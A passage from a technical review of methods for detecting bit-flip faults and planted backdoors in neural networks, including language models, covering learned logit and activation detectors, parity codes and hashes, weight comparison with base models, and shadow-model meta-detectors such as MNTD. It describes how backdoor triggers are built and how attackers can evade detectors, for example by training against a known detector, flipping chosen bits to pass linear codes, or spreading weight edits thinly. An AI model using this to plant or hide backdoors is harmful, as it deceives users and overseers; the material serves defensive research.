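Cano-Páez and colleagues give a more explicit reason why logits should reveal a fault. The early layers of an image classifier map each image to a point in a feature space. Averaging the points for all images of class i gives a centroid μ_i, and the similarity between μ_i and μ_j measures how similarly the network represents the two classes. The final layers carry these similarities into the logits. In their digit network, an image of a 5 typically produces its next-highest logits for 3, 8 and 9, while an image of a 7 produces them for 1, 3 and 9. The damaged network's answer of 7 for a handwritten 5 therefore did not fit its other logits.

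They write R for the relation that the logits should satisfy, and state the aim as

z(x) ∈ R ⇔ ŷ = y,

where z(x) is the list of logits for input x, ŷ is the network's answer and y is the correct one. Instead of calculating R, they train the detector to approximate it. Taken literally, the condition is too strong, because an intact network also makes mistakes, and some of these come with logits that fit the wrong class well. The training set avoids this difficulty by leaving out every input that the intact network gets wrong.

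The ESupNNet detector was tested on two networks that sort photographs into the 1,000 classes of ImageNet-1K and three that use the ten classes of CIFAR-10. Its training set has the same number of examples for every class, 800 for ImageNet-1K and 17,200 for CIFAR-10. Its inputs are rescaled so that it can't rely only on abnormally large values. For ImageNet-1K, the detector takes 1,000 logits and has two hidden layers, of 250 and 100 units.

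For validation, they drew ten balanced datasets at random from a larger stock. Each time, they trained a detector on 80% of the data and tested it on the remaining 20%. The averages at a threshold of 0.5 were:

| Main network | Images | Accuracy of the main network | Detection rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet-1K | 80.86% | 92.31% | 3.79% |
| EfficientNetV2-Small | ImageNet-1K | 84.23% | 95.40% | 2.57% |
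| MobileNetV3-Small | CIFAR-10 | 93.21% | 91.45% | 11.99% |
| ShuffleNetV2 | CIFAR-10 | 95.12% | 93.72% | 7.15% |
| MNASNet | CIFAR-10 | 91.68% | 94.18% | 7.61% |

The CCED pattern does not appear here, as the two least accurate main networks have the fewest false alarms. Cano-Páez and colleagues suggest this may be because 1,000 logits carry more information than ten. Excluding the intact network's mistakes also removes many of the messy fault-free cases that worsened CCED's results.

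The standard deviation across the ten rounds is below one percentage point for every rate, so the results don't depend on one round's random draw. But all ten rounds use the same stock of images and flips, and most of those images seem to come from the main networks' training data. CIFAR-10 has 6,000 images per class, 5,000 of them for training, and the stock for MobileNetV3 averages 5,762 correctly classified images per class. Networks tend to be more confident on images they were trained on, so false alarms may be more common on new images.

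With one corrupted answer in a million, more than 99.99% of the ResNet-50 detector's alarms are false, but the actual base rate depends on the memory. Wen, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding LLM Hallucinations Caused by Soft Errors*, list typical bit error rates, the share of bits that are wrong. They give 10⁻¹² to 10⁻¹¹ for server memory with error correction, and 10⁻¹⁰ to 10⁻⁸ for memory on the chip at normal voltage. ResNet-50 has about 25 million weights, or 400 million bits at 16 bits each, and the injection counts of Cano-Páez and colleagues suggest that about 1.8% of flips in its weights produce a wrong answer. This gives a rough estimate:

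| Bit error rate | Expected flipped bits | Corrupted answers | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻¹¹ | 0.004 | 1 in 14,000 | 0.2% |
| 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.04 | 1 in 1,400 | 1.8% |
| 10⁻⁸ | 4 | 1 in 14 | 65% |

On protected server memory, almost every alarm would be false. The detector is more useful on hardware with frequent errors, such as chips that run at reduced voltage to save power or satellites exposed to radiation.

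### Accuracy with the detector attached

Cano-Páez and colleagues also give each network's accuracy without faults, first on its own and then with the detector, but they never define the second figure. With the detector, accuracy falls from 93.21% to 87.16% for MobileNetV3 but rises from 80.86% to 81.62% for ResNet-50. A detector that only raises alarms can't correct an intact network's answers, so false alarms alone don't explain both changes. The MobileNetV3 figures therefore don't show that false alarms affect six images in a hundred.

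The figures make sense if a run counts as a success in two situations: the answer is right and there is no alarm, or the answer is wrong and there is one. The score would then be

a(1 − F) + (1 − a)W,

where a is the accuracy of the main network alone, F is the false-positive rate, and W is the share of the intact network's own mistakes that set off an alarm. For MobileNetV3, the first term is 93.21% × 88.01%, or 82.0%. The remaining 5.1 points would come from flagged mistakes, which means that the detector flags about three quarters of them.

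On this reading, about 11.2% of all images get a right answer and a false alarm, nearly twice the apparent loss of six points. If the system reruns each flagged image and accepts an unchanged answer, its accuracy stays at 93.21%, but it needs extra computation. If it discards every flagged answer, it loses these right answers along with most of the wrong ones.

The same scoring explains some odd results at higher bit error rates. Cano-Páez and colleagues flipped bits at 13 rates between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻², with 100 simulations at each. Their table gives the drop from the fault-free score, which implies these scores with the detector attached:

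| Main network | No faults | 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 81.62% | 80.64% | 99.60% | 79.78% |
| EfficientNetV2-Small | 85.52% | 83.92% | 69.32% | 0% |
| MobileNetV3-Small | 87.16% | 87.08% | 76.24% | 85.42% |
| ShuffleNetV2 | 90.40% | 90.58% | 80.58% | 86.64% |
| MNASNet | 90.37% | 90.38% | 86.20% | 77.06% |

The 99.6% figure must include wrong answers that the detector flagged, because even the intact ResNet-50 classifies only 80.86% of images correctly. If damage reduced the main network to guessing, a detector that flagged every input would score 99.9% with 1,000 classes and 90% with ten. A high score on a badly damaged network is therefore weak evidence that the detector works well.

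The three CIFAR-10 detectors do worse at a fault rate of 10⁻⁶, where they misclassify between 14% and 24% of runs. Their training data contained only single bit flips, and Cano-Páez and colleagues suggest adding examples with several. EfficientNetV2 has a score of zero at 10⁻⁴ because its runs produce only infinite or undefined numbers. A simple filter can catch these, and the researchers excluded such runs from the scores.

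### What a rerun can repair

After an alarm, CCED reloads the parameters and runs the input again. If the alarm returns, the system ignores it and accepts the second answer. This rule assumes that a soft error affects only the copy of the parameters inside the processor and disappears when that copy is replaced. Under that assumption, a repeated alarm must be false, perhaps caused by an image that is hard for the main network to classify.

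The rule fails when a fault is lasting. If the flipped bit is in the main memory from which the system reloads, the second run uses the same damaged weight and gives the same wrong answer. The detector correctly raises the alarm again, but the system accepts the answer anyway. The language-model detector of Zhu and colleagues uses the same rule and has the same weakness.

A designer could narrow the gap by counting repeated alarms across many inputs. Suppose a lasting fault corrupts 20% of ResNet-50's answers and the detector's error rates stay the same. The share of runs with a repeated alarm then rises from about 4% to 21%, an increase that would be detectable within a few hundred runs. If the fault corrupts only 1% of answers, the share rises from 3.8% to 4.7%, and it would take thousands of runs to distinguish that increase from chance.

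Another option is to test the main network on an input with a known output. *LM-Fix* (2025) periodically runs a fixed test input through a language model and compares the result with a stored one. It detects up to 99% of single-bit flips and adds roughly 1% to 7.7% to the running time. Periodic tests can catch a lasting fault but will miss a soft error that comes and goes between them. Engineers can also check the weights directly for lasting faults, using parity bits or hashes.

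Even a brief fault during training can do lasting damage, because its effects may persist in the weights. Altenbernd and Wiesner (2026), in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, injected faults into the matrix multiplications of language models with 60 million to 1.3 billion parameters. Some of the faults permanently changed the course of training. Recomputing the latest training step when their detector flagged a suspicious update limited the harm.

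*TrainSDC* also repeats a suspicious step before applying the update. It uses recomputation and a calibrated threshold instead of a trained classifier. It caught 71% of the faults injected into a Llama model and 63% of those in a Qwen model. When a fault corrupted only ten numbers, it caught 43% and 41%, respectively. It has a very low false-positive rate but misses many faults, some of which may have been harmless.

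### Reading activations instead of outputs

Detectors that read internal activations can sometimes detect a fault close to where it happens. Geissler and colleagues built one on the observation that a memory fault usually makes a few activations extremely large, while noise or blur in the input shifts many activations slightly. For each layer, their method sums the activations in each feature map (the output of one filter) and takes eleven quantiles of these sums, from the smallest to the largest. It compares the quantiles with the ranges seen in fault-free runs, and a decision tree predicts from the results whether something is wrong.

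The method caught at least 98% of the runs in which a fault changed the result, for two image classifiers and three object detectors. The cases included memory faults and noisy, blurred and low-contrast images. Memory faults were the hardest to catch, and for one object detector the detection rate for these alone was 90.6%.

Two to four quantiles from two or three layers were usually enough to keep at least 95% of the original performance. One of those layers generally had to be near the end of the network, because a fault does not affect the activations of earlier layers. With so few quantiles, the check added 0.3–1.6% to the running time of the object detectors, but 10.7% for ResNet-50 and 53.8% for AlexNet, an older and smaller classifier.

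Geissler and colleagues report that about 96% or more of alarms were correct, on data with roughly two faulty cases for every sound one. Their false-positive rates for individual types of fault were 0.2–0.4%. Even at 0.2%, only about a third of alarms would be correct if one case in a thousand were faulty. Each experiment used only 100 images, with 100 random faults per image, so it covered a much wider range of faults than of inputs.

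In *BARE-AI*, Rahaman, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2026) build the monitoring into the chip. Hardware counters record statistics for each layer, such as the share of activations that are zero and how heavy the tails of their distribution are, and a small trained classifier on the chip uses them to detect faults. The design adds about 10% to inference time, or about 6% in a lower-overhead setting. They report detection accuracy of up to 98% for image models and 74–95% for language models, with both random and deliberately chosen bit flips. These figures count both missed faults and false alarms as errors, so they are not detection rates.

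The tests include adaptive attacks, which most studies of soft errors leave out. However, an attacker may still find bit flips that barely change the monitored statistics.

### Language models

CCED is awkward to use on a model that writes text. The detector would have to process tens of thousands of softmax values at every step, one for each word or word fragment the model could output, and many commercial models don't provide the full list. Zhu and colleagues therefore use a random forest that takes 16 features of the finished text, including the frequencies of vowels, of verbs and of words with the same letter three times in a row.

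The detector was tested on T5, which summarized news articles, and OPUS-MT, which translated Chinese into English. It missed 11% of the faulty summaries and 9% of the faulty translations, with false-positive rates of 2% and 1%. Catching about 95% of errors would require rerunning roughly 20% of the inputs that the models had processed correctly.

These rates rest on a small number of faults. For each model, Zhu and colleagues found 100 flips that changed at least one output. For T5, they collected 11,490 faulty summaries from those flips, then used 80% of all the summaries, faulty and sound, for training and 20% for testing. They describe a split by text, not by fault, so texts produced by the same flip probably appear in both sets. Some flips in T5 produce the same string of nonsense whatever the input, and the detector may have learned that string in training. A better test would keep all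 the texts from some faults out of the training set. With 20 faults held out this way, a measured detection rate of 89% would have a standard error of about seven points if each fault were always caught or always missed.

Letter patterns and word classes also carry little information about meaning. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that methods of this kind accept a sentence like "I play melon". Experiments by Wen and colleagues suggest that this weakness is serious. The researchers flipped bits at various rates in models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and sorted the bad answers to mathematics and programming problems into four types: nonsense, drift into another language, fluent text with faulty logic, and answers that stop too early. Nonsense dominated at high error rates, but at low rates most of the bad answers were fluent and wrong.

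Some of those wrong answers probably had nothing to do with faults. At 16 bits per weight, a model with 8 billion parameters has about 128 billion bits, so at an error rate of 10⁻¹² per bit, most runs would have no flipped bits. At 10⁻⁹, the model would have about 128 flipped bits, and fluent text with faulty logic was still the main type of error in programming. A detector that uses only the surface features of the text will therefore work best when the damage is already obvious to a reader, and worst at the error rates of ordinary hardware.

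### Faults in the detector itself

The detector's weights are also stored in memory, so faults can change them too. The CCED experiments and those of Cano-Páez and colleagues used faults injected only into the main network, so their results are for an intact detector.

This is a reasonable simplification for soft errors. The largest ESupNNet detector, relative to its main network, adds 1.13% to the parameter count, so if faults were equally likely to hit any stored bit, about one in ninety would hit the detector. Such a fault might cause a false alarm and an unnecessary rerun. For it to hide a wrong answer, another fault would have to hit the main network during the same run.

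A lasting fault in the detector is more dangerous. A flip in the final layer could push every score above the threshold, which an operator would quickly notice, or below it, so that the detector never raises an alarm. When real errors are rare, the only sign of the second failure would be that the usual false alarms had stopped.

Some researchers consider faults in the checker itself. *Custom Algorithm-based Fault Tolerance for Attention Layers in Transformers* (2025) includes tests with bit flips in the registers of a checker that uses checksums, not a trained classifier. These flips cause false alarms, but they make up a smaller share of all random flips as the protected layer grows. Rahaman and colleagues argue that their on-chip monitor is not exposed to the same attacks as the model's weights.

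Learned detectors are small, so protecting them adds little overhead. Three copies of the MobileNetV3 detector, combined by majority vote, would together have about 3.4% as many parameters as the main network. The system could also periodically test the detector on stored logits from known faults to check that it still raises an alarm.

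## Parity checks, hashes and comparison with original weights

Engineers estimate a learned detector's detection rate by injecting bit flips, so the estimate applies to the flips they injected. Some older checks store a short summary of the correct weights and recompute it later to see whether it has changed. Engineers can work out mathematically which changes to the weights these checks will catch.

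### One parity bit

Suppose memory holds a weight as the eight bits 01001101. In two's complement, the usual format for signed whole numbers, the first bit counts as −128 and the others as 64, 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1, so this weight is 77. A parity bit records whether the number of ones is even or odd. Here there are four ones, so it records even. When the system reads the weight, it counts the ones again and compares the result with the parity bit.

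Each flip adds or removes a one, so it switches the count between even and odd. The parity check therefore detects any odd number of flips and misses any even number. For example, it detects a flip of the first bit, which turns 77 into −51, but misses flips of both the first and last bits, which turn 77 into −52. Of the 255 ways to flip at least one of the eight bits, parity detects 128 and misses 127.

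A parity check does much better than a coin toss against random faults because double flips, which it misses, are rare. If each of the nine bits (eight data bits and the parity bit) flips independently with probability p, the chance of one flip is about 9p and the chance of two is about 36p². At p = 10⁻⁸, roughly one double flip occurs for every 25 million single flips. The estimate fails if faults hit neighbouring bits together, and an attacker can evade the check by flipping two bits.

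### Checksums and error-correcting codes

A checksum covers many weights at once, which saves storage. The simplest kind adds up a group of weights and stores the total. It catches any single bit flip but misses two that cancel, such as when one weight gains 64 and another loses 64.

*RADAR* (2021) describes two remedies. The system uses a secret key to choose which weights to add to a group's total and which to subtract, so an attacker without the key can't tell whether two changes will cancel. It also forms each group from weights that lie apart in memory, such as numbers 0, 8, 16 and so on up to 120, which spreads a cluster of flips over several groups. If the key is random and the total keeps all its digits, two changes of equal size in the same group still cancel half the time.

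An error-correcting code stores several parity bits, each computed from a different selection of the data bits. The main hardware checker in *SANAI* works on blocks of 16 eight-bit weights. It computes 14 parity bits from the top seven bits of every weight and stores them in the lowest bits of 14 of the weights. Any two valid blocks differ in at least five of the 126 data and parity bits, so the checker detects any one to four flips among them. Heavy random damage goes undetected only if it produces a valid block, with probability 2⁻¹⁴, or 1 in 16,384.

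The same code can repair up to two flips by restoring the nearest valid block, but with three flips the nearest valid block may be the wrong one. In tests of a correcting version, the hardware silently wrote wrong weights into 47% of blocks with three flips. This is close to the expected 49%, since 8,002 of the 16,384 possible patterns of 14 parity bits match a block with at most two flips. The designers therefore limited the hardware to raising an alarm and left repairs to software with a separate code.

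An attacker can try to overload an error-correcting code by concentrating bit flips in a few blocks. In six tests with 500 chosen flips, between 9 and 49 blocks received more than four errors, the most that the software code could repair. Using a secret key to scatter neighbouring weights across different blocks solved this in five of the tests. In the sixth, with ResNet-18 on ImageNet, the code repaired every protected block, but accuracy stayed at 1.5%. The code covered only about 10% of the weights, and the flips had also damaged unprotected weights.

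The hardware checker also masks its parity bits with a secret sequence, so that an attacker can't simply recompute them after changing a weight. An attacker who knows the code and can flip chosen bits can still pass the check by flipping exactly those in which two valid blocks differ, of which there are at least five. This works whatever the mask, because the code is linear.

### Cryptographic hashes

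A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any length into a fixed number of bits, k, and even a one-bit change in the file changes the result unpredictably. If the result for a changed file is equally likely to be any of the 2ᵏ possible values, it matches the stored hash with probability 2⁻ᵏ. This is 1 in 256 for k = 8, about 1 in 4.3 billion for k = 32, and about 1 in 10⁷⁷ for k = 256, a common length. The probability doesn't depend on how many bits flipped or whether that number was even.

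The formula applies to random changes, but an attacker can alter a file repeatedly until it matches a short hash. A 32-bit hash takes about four billion tries, which an ordinary computer can make. The same attack is infeasible against a secure 256-bit hash. An attacker who can rewrite both the weights and the stored hash can still make them agree, unless the publisher signs the hash with a private key.

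Checking a hash at download does not reveal bits that flip in memory later. *HASHTAG* (2021) therefore uses hash signatures to check weights while the network is in service. The paper argues that checksums over large groups miss more changes because they fail to detect certain even numbers of flips.

### Detection by bit position

*SANAI*, published in November 2026, reports measurements of two hardware checkers on a small image classifier with 140,384 eight-bit weights. The researchers tested each checker on 70,192 injected faults, one for each bit position in each of 8,774 blocks. The first checker is the block code described above. The second multiplies each weight in a block by +1 or −1 according to a secret pattern, adds the results, rounds the sum to a multiple of 64, and stores whether it is an even or odd multiple.

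| Flipped bit | Change in the weight, in steps | Block code | Rounded sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 (sign) | 128 | 100% | 0% |
| 6 | 64 | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 32 | 100% | 50.4% |
| 4 | 16 | 100% | 23.4% |
| 3 | 8 | 100% | 11.3% |
| 2 | 4 | 100% | 6.1% |
| 1 | 2 | 100% | 2.9% |
| 0 | 1 | 100% | 1.4% |

The second checker's results follow from its rounding to multiples of 64. A flip that changes the sum by 64 always moves it to an adjacent multiple and changes the parity. A flip that changes the sum by 32 does so about half the time, one that changes it by 16 about a quarter of the time, and so on. A sign flip changes the sum by 128, which is exactly two multiples, so the parity stays the same and the checker misses every sign flip.

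The researchers describe the low-order flips that escape detection as harmless to accuracy. This is plausible because flipping the lowest bit moves a weight by one step out of 256, but the detection test did not measure accuracy after each escaped flip. The second checker catches 24% of flips across all bit positions, but that average hides a serious problem, which is that about one in six of the flips it misses is a sign flip, the largest change a single bit can make. The researchers chose the block code as their main design for this reason.

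The 100% figures for the block code also mean more than a perfect score for a learned detector would, because the code's coverage is proven. The experiment mainly confirms that the circuit implements the code correctly. For a learned detector, no misses in 8,774 trials would show only that the miss rate on similar faults is below about 0.03%. The block code doesn't cover the lowest bits of two weights in every block, so the checker can't detect a flip there, although such a flip changes the weight by only one step.

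### Range checks

A range check tests activations instead of weights. Engineers record the smallest and largest values that each layer produces on clean inputs, and the system flags or clips anything outside that range. *SANAI* cites work from 2019 and 2020 on clipping, and Rahaman and colleagues list range restriction among the earlier defences against bit flips. These checks take little compute and catch the very large values that a flipped exponent bit can produce. They miss any fault that leaves the activations within their usual range, and unlike parity, they don't guarantee detection of any specific number of flips.

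### What a changed weight tells the user

Parity bits, codes and hashes show that the weights have changed since someone made the reference, but they can't show that the reference was good. If the person who trained the backdoored digit classifier of Gu and colleagues had published a hash of it, every buyer's copy would match that hash.

These checks also can't show whether a change affected any answer. In the MobileNetV3 experiments of Cano-Páez and colleagues, roughly one flip in 80 caused a wrong answer on the image being processed. A parity check would have correctly reported a memory change for all 80. Reloading the weights is still worthwhile because it removes faults that might have caused a wrong answer later.

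If the weights are intact but the processor multiplies them incorrectly, a check on stored weights will find nothing, while a detector that reads activations or outputs may pick up the resulting errors.

| Check | Coverage | Overhead | Changes the network? | Reference needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One parity bit per eight-bit weight | Every odd number of flips | 12.5% more storage | No | Parity of the good weights |
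| Block code inside the weights | Up to four flips among 126 bits | 0.41% more chip area, no extra storage | Yes, the lowest bits | Parity of the good weights |
| 256-bit hash | Practically any change | 32 bytes, plus reading all the weights | No | Hash of the good weights |
| Range check | Activations outside the recorded range | A comparison for each value | Only if it clips values | Ranges from clean runs |
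| Classifier on logits, such as ESupNNet | 91–95% of wrong answers in tests with single flips | 0.3–1.1% more parameters, plus reruns | No | None in use, but an intact network for training |
| Classifier on activation statistics in the chip | 74–98% accuracy in tests | Under 4% more area, about 10% more time | No | Clean activation statistics |

The block code's change to the network appears to be harmless. Accuracy did not drop in a test on 1,000 images, and the checker raised no false alarms on 100 images without faults. A conventional code with the same 14 parity bits would leave the weights unchanged but need 10.94% more storage.

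Rahaman and colleagues argue that a learned monitor has another advantage: its overhead stays the same however many bits an attacker flips, whereas an error-correcting code needs more parity bits to tolerate more flips. This is true for repair, but a fixed-length 256-bit hash is enough to detect any number of flips. *HASHTAG* argues against learned detectors because they are limited by their own accuracy, have higher overhead and are themselves vulnerable to fault attacks. For weights that should never change, hashes and other calculated checks are clearly better at finding changes. Learned detectors such as ESupNNet and CCED are more useful for judging whether a particular answer is wrong.

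### Comparing a model with its base

Someone who downloads a supposedly unmodified model can compare it with the publisher's copy, and any difference is suspicious. But many downloads are fine-tuned versions of a base model. Fine-tuning legitimately changes the weights, so the hash will never match the base model's, and the defender has to judge what kind of change was made.

*SilentCall* (2026) tests a comparison with original weights on language models that have hidden backdoors in their use of software tools. The researchers measured how far each poisoned model had drifted from its base, and did the same for a clean model fine-tuned by the same recipe on the same data without the poisoned half. For each group of weights, they calculated the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which is the largest gap between two distributions in the share of values below any given point, and kept the highest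 result. The poisoned model drifted further at both sizes tested, even after the same number of training steps. Comparing activations on 500 prompts without the trigger separated the poisoned model from the clean one at the larger size, but barely did so at the smaller size.

The method requires the defender to know how the suspect model was trained, but this information may not be available for a model uploaded by a stranger. Without it, a clean model could look suspicious just because it had more training.

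Microsoft's guidance of November 2026 concerns much smaller edits. Its researchers had planted a backdoor in a language model by modifying fewer than ten rarely active neurons, without retraining, and the model still behaved normally in standard safety evaluations. They had not seen attackers use the technique. According to Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*, the company advises users to compare every checkpoint (a saved set of weights) with its declared base model before deployment and after each update. Legitimate fine-tuning tends to change weights broadly, while planted neurons tend to appear as large changes in a few places. Dimitris Papailiopoulos, a principal researcher at Microsoft, said that reliable detection requires the original weights and that "no scan can prove beyond any doubt that a model is safe". The Russian-language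 report *Microsoft научилась прятать бэкдор в 10 нейронах* (2026) adds that Microsoft is working on cryptographic signatures to confirm a model's integrity.

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic can miss a backdoor confined to a few neurons, because it can rise by no more than the share of weights that changed. An edit to ten neurons in a layer of 10,000 adds at most 0.001. A search for a few large changes could miss a backdoor that fine-tuning has spread thinly over all the weights, and an attacker who expects this search has a reason to spread the changes.

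Microsoft also recommends using advanced AI agents to inspect weights, and reports that they can spot anomalous edits. In ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’*, Kevin Kirkwood, chief information security officer at the security company Exabeam, reasonably objected that Microsoft gave no operational detection rates, false-positive rates or costs. He added that catching experimental edits does not show that the agents can reliably catch edits designed to evade them.

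Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) tested a related task in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*. They gave GPT-6 Astra, a language model from OpenAI, the weights of two small language models as plain text, without letting it run any code, and told it that one was poisoned. When the poison had been present throughout training, Astra chose the right model in all 10 runs. When the poison came from extra training afterwards, Astra was right in 7 of 10 runs, and guessing would do at least that well about one time in six. With pairs of adapters (small sets of added weights that fine-tune a model), it did no better than chance at picking the one with a backdoor, and it never identified a trigger.

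These were forced choices between two models, so they give no false-positive rate. Astra also had both the clean and the poisoned model to compare, though neither was labelled. A user checking a single download has no second model to compare it with and doesn't know whether anything is wrong.

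## Experiments on collections of clean and backdoored image classifiers

A user who has only one downloaded network and no original to compare it with can still use shadow models, which are clean and backdoored networks that a defender trains as examples for a detector. The detector can only learn differences that appear in these examples.

### How MNTD works

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2019) built a detector of this kind, Meta Neural Trojan Detection (MNTD), in *Detecting AI Trojans Using Meta Neural Analysis*. "Trojan" is another word for a backdoor. They assume a defender who can send inputs to the suspect network and read the probabilities it returns, but can't see its weights. The defender also has a small clean dataset, which in most experiments is 2% of the task's training data.

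The defender first trains 2,048 clean shadow models on this small dataset, each from different random starting weights. They are poor classifiers, averaging 39% accuracy on CIFAR-10 compared with 61% for the clean networks that the detector has to check. They are still useful because the detector only needs to learn what a backdoor changes.

Next, the defender trains 2,048 shadow models with backdoors. Since nobody knows which trigger a real attacker would choose, a procedure called jumbo learning draws a new attack at random for each network. It turns an ordinary input x into

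x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · ((1 − α)t + αx)

and gives the result the label that the attacker wants. The mask m is 1 where the trigger covers the image and 0 elsewhere, t is the trigger's pattern, and α is its transparency. If a pixel has brightness 0.2, the trigger's value there is 1 and α is 0.6, the new brightness is 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.52. On image tasks, about four in five of these networks get a square patch of between 2 × 2 and 5 × 5 pixels at a random position, and the rest get a faint pattern over the whole image. The pixel values, the target label and the share of poisoned training data (5% to 50%) are also random.

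The detector needs a list of numbers in the same format from every network. MNTD sends each network the same ten query inputs and joins the outputs, which gives 100 probabilities for a ten-class task. A small two-layer network turns these into a score.

Random queries reveal little, because a backdoored network behaves like a clean one on most inputs. Xu and colleagues therefore train the queries and the detector together. Let f_i be the i-th shadow model, and let b_i be 1 if it has a backdoor and 0 if it doesn't. Training looks for the queries x₁, …, x₁₀ and detector weights θ that minimize

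Σ_i L( META( f_i(x₁), …, f_i(x₁₀); θ ), b_i ),

where META is the detector's score and L is a loss that grows as the score departs from the correct label. The queries start as random noise, and each training step changes their pixels slightly in the direction that reduces the loss. Calculating that direction requires the weights of the shadow models, which the defender has. To check a suspect network, the defender only has to send it the ten finished queries.

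For MNIST, preparing the detector took about 14 hours on one graphics card, and checking a network then took 2.6 milliseconds. Preparation was practical because a shadow model for MNIST trains in 12 seconds. Each new task needs a new set of shadow models, and for large networks thousands of training runs would take a great deal of computation. Xu and colleagues found that 128 clean and 128 backdoored shadow models gave good results, although accuracy kept improving with more.

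Kolouri, Saha and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Litmus Patterns*, developed a detector closely related to MNTD. Like MNTD, it feeds a few input patterns to a network and classifies the network from its output, with the patterns and the classifier optimized together. They tested it on thousands of networks with different architectures, trained on MNIST, CIFAR-10, the traffic signs of GTSRB, and Tiny ImageNet, a set of photographs in 200 classes. According to Guo and colleagues, one difference is that the backdoored training examples for Universal Litmus Patterns have fixed square triggers, while those for MNTD have triggers of random shape, size and transparency. A detector trained only on fixed squares is probably more likely to miss other triggers.

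### MNTD's results

Xu and colleagues tested MNTD on 256 clean networks per task and 256 backdoored networks for each type of trigger. The table gives the AUCs for MNTD and for a version that they trained only on clean shadow models:

| Task | Trigger | MNTD | Clean-only version |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | Small patch | 0.998 | 0.616 |
| MNIST digits | Faint, whole input | Above 0.999 | 0.5 or less |
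| CIFAR-10 photographs | Small patch | 0.920 | 0.640 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | Faint, whole input | 0.955 | 0.738 |
| Spoken commands | Short segment | 0.999 | 0.875 |
| Spoken commands | Faint, whole input | 0.998 | 0.859 |
| Electricity use | Short segment | 0.981 | 0.944 |
| Electricity use | Faint, whole input | Above 0.999 | Above 0.999 |
| Film reviews | One or two words | 0.892 | 0.5 or less |

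The version of MNTD trained only on clean models does no better than guessing on some tasks, so most of MNTD's success on those tasks comes from training on backdoored models.

According to *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* (2022), one of the later re-tests, MNTD's threshold is the median score of the shadow models used in training. Half of those models are backdoored, so the false-alarm and miss rates are about equal. If the scores of clean and backdoored networks are normally distributed with the same spread, an AUC of 0.920 means about 16% of clean networks are flagged and about 16% of backdoored ones are missed. If one network in a thousand has a backdoor, only about 0.5% of flagged networks would be backdoored.

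Xu and colleagues made sure that no attack setting appeared in both training and these tests, but the settings come from nearly the same distribution, so the triggers are similar. They then tested attacks outside that distribution. MNTD's AUC for larger triggers in the shape of an apple, a heart, a watermark, a diagonal or four corners was 0.967 to 0.999 on MNIST and 0.894 to 0.976 on CIFAR-10. It was at least 0.986 on three tasks for backdoors that shift every class to the next one, although the training examples had a single target class. MNTD also did well on two attacks that don't work by simply poisoning the training data, with AUCs between 0.928 and 0.9999. In one, the attacker retrains a finished network on a trigger generated from that network, and in the other, the backdoor stays dormant until the user fine-tunes the model.

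This is good evidence that the detector has learned more than a list of triggers. But in all these tests, the shadow models had the same architecture and task as the networks under test. When Xu and colleagues trained the detector on five architectures and tested it on a sixth, using networks that tell cats from dogs, the AUC fell to between 0.81 and 0.90. Each test used only 16 clean and 16 backdoored networks, so the standard error is about 0.07 and the differences between the six architectures could easily be due to chance. The AUC for small patches on CIFAR-10 also fell, from 0.920 to 0.834, when the shadow models were trained on different data, ten classes from Tiny ImageNet.

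An attacker who has a copy of the detector can evade it completely. Xu and colleagues added the detector's score to the loss that the attacker minimizes while training the backdoored network. The detector classified all the resulting networks as clean, and they lost negligible accuracy. To counter this, the defender can give the detector random weights, keep them secret, and train only the queries. The attacker then has to train against a different random detector. Against this attack, the AUC averaged 0.89 across the nine tests, with a low of 0.756. The defence depends on the weights staying secret and was tested against only one kind of attack.

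### Detectors that read weights

For a detector that reads weights, the order of neurons is a difficulty. A network with one hidden layer computes

y = W₂ φ(W₁x + b₁) + b₂.

Suppose someone swaps the third and seventh hidden neurons, moving each one's incoming weights, bias and outgoing weights together. Every sum in the next layer then has the same terms in a different order, so the output stays the same. In general, if P is a matrix that reorders the neurons,

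W₂Pᵀ φ(PW₁x + Pb₁) + b₂ = W₂ φ(W₁x + b₁) + b₂,

because φ acts on each number separately and PᵀP changes nothing. A layer of 32 neurons has about 2.6 × 10³⁵ possible orders. Which neuron ends up with which role depends on the random starting weights, so the 500th weight of one network usually has nothing to do with the 500th weight of another. A classifier that reads the weights as a plain list would have to learn to recognize the same backdoor in every arrangement.

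One solution is to first put the neurons into a standard order, for example by matching them to those of a reference network. The designer can also use quantities that don't depend on order, such as a layer's average weight, or train the detector on shuffled copies of each network. The difficulty is smaller for weights next to the input pixels or output classes, which have fixed positions. It is also smaller when all the networks have been fine-tuned from the same starting weights, because most neurons then keep their places.

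Langosco, Alex and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Backdoors with Meta-Models*, trained a detector network that takes another network's parameters as input. Their collection contained about 4,000 clean and backdoored CIFAR-10 networks. When the test triggers came from the same distribution as the training triggers, the detector was right more than 99% of the time. For backdoors from outside that distribution, they claim only "some success". If half of the test networks were clean, an accuracy of 99% would be consistent with a false-positive rate of up to 2%.

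Simpler classifiers can also work. In *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification*, Huster, Lin and colleagues (2024) trained a linear binary classifier on the processed weights of many models and report that it does remarkably well across many existing datasets. If a linear rule is enough, the backdoored networks in those collections must differ from the clean ones in a fairly simple way. This difference may come from the backdoors themselves or from how people built the collections.

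*Advancing Security in AI Systems* (2024) uses a narrow collection of 450 MNIST networks that all have the same architecture. Half are backdoored, all with the same white 4 × 4 patch as the trigger, which makes the network classify a 0 as a 9. The detector was trained on 400 of the networks and tested on the other 50. A perfect score would show only that it can recognize this one attack in this one architecture. With about 25 clean networks in the test, even a result with no false alarms would be compatible with a true false-positive rate of up to 11%.

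### DFBScanner

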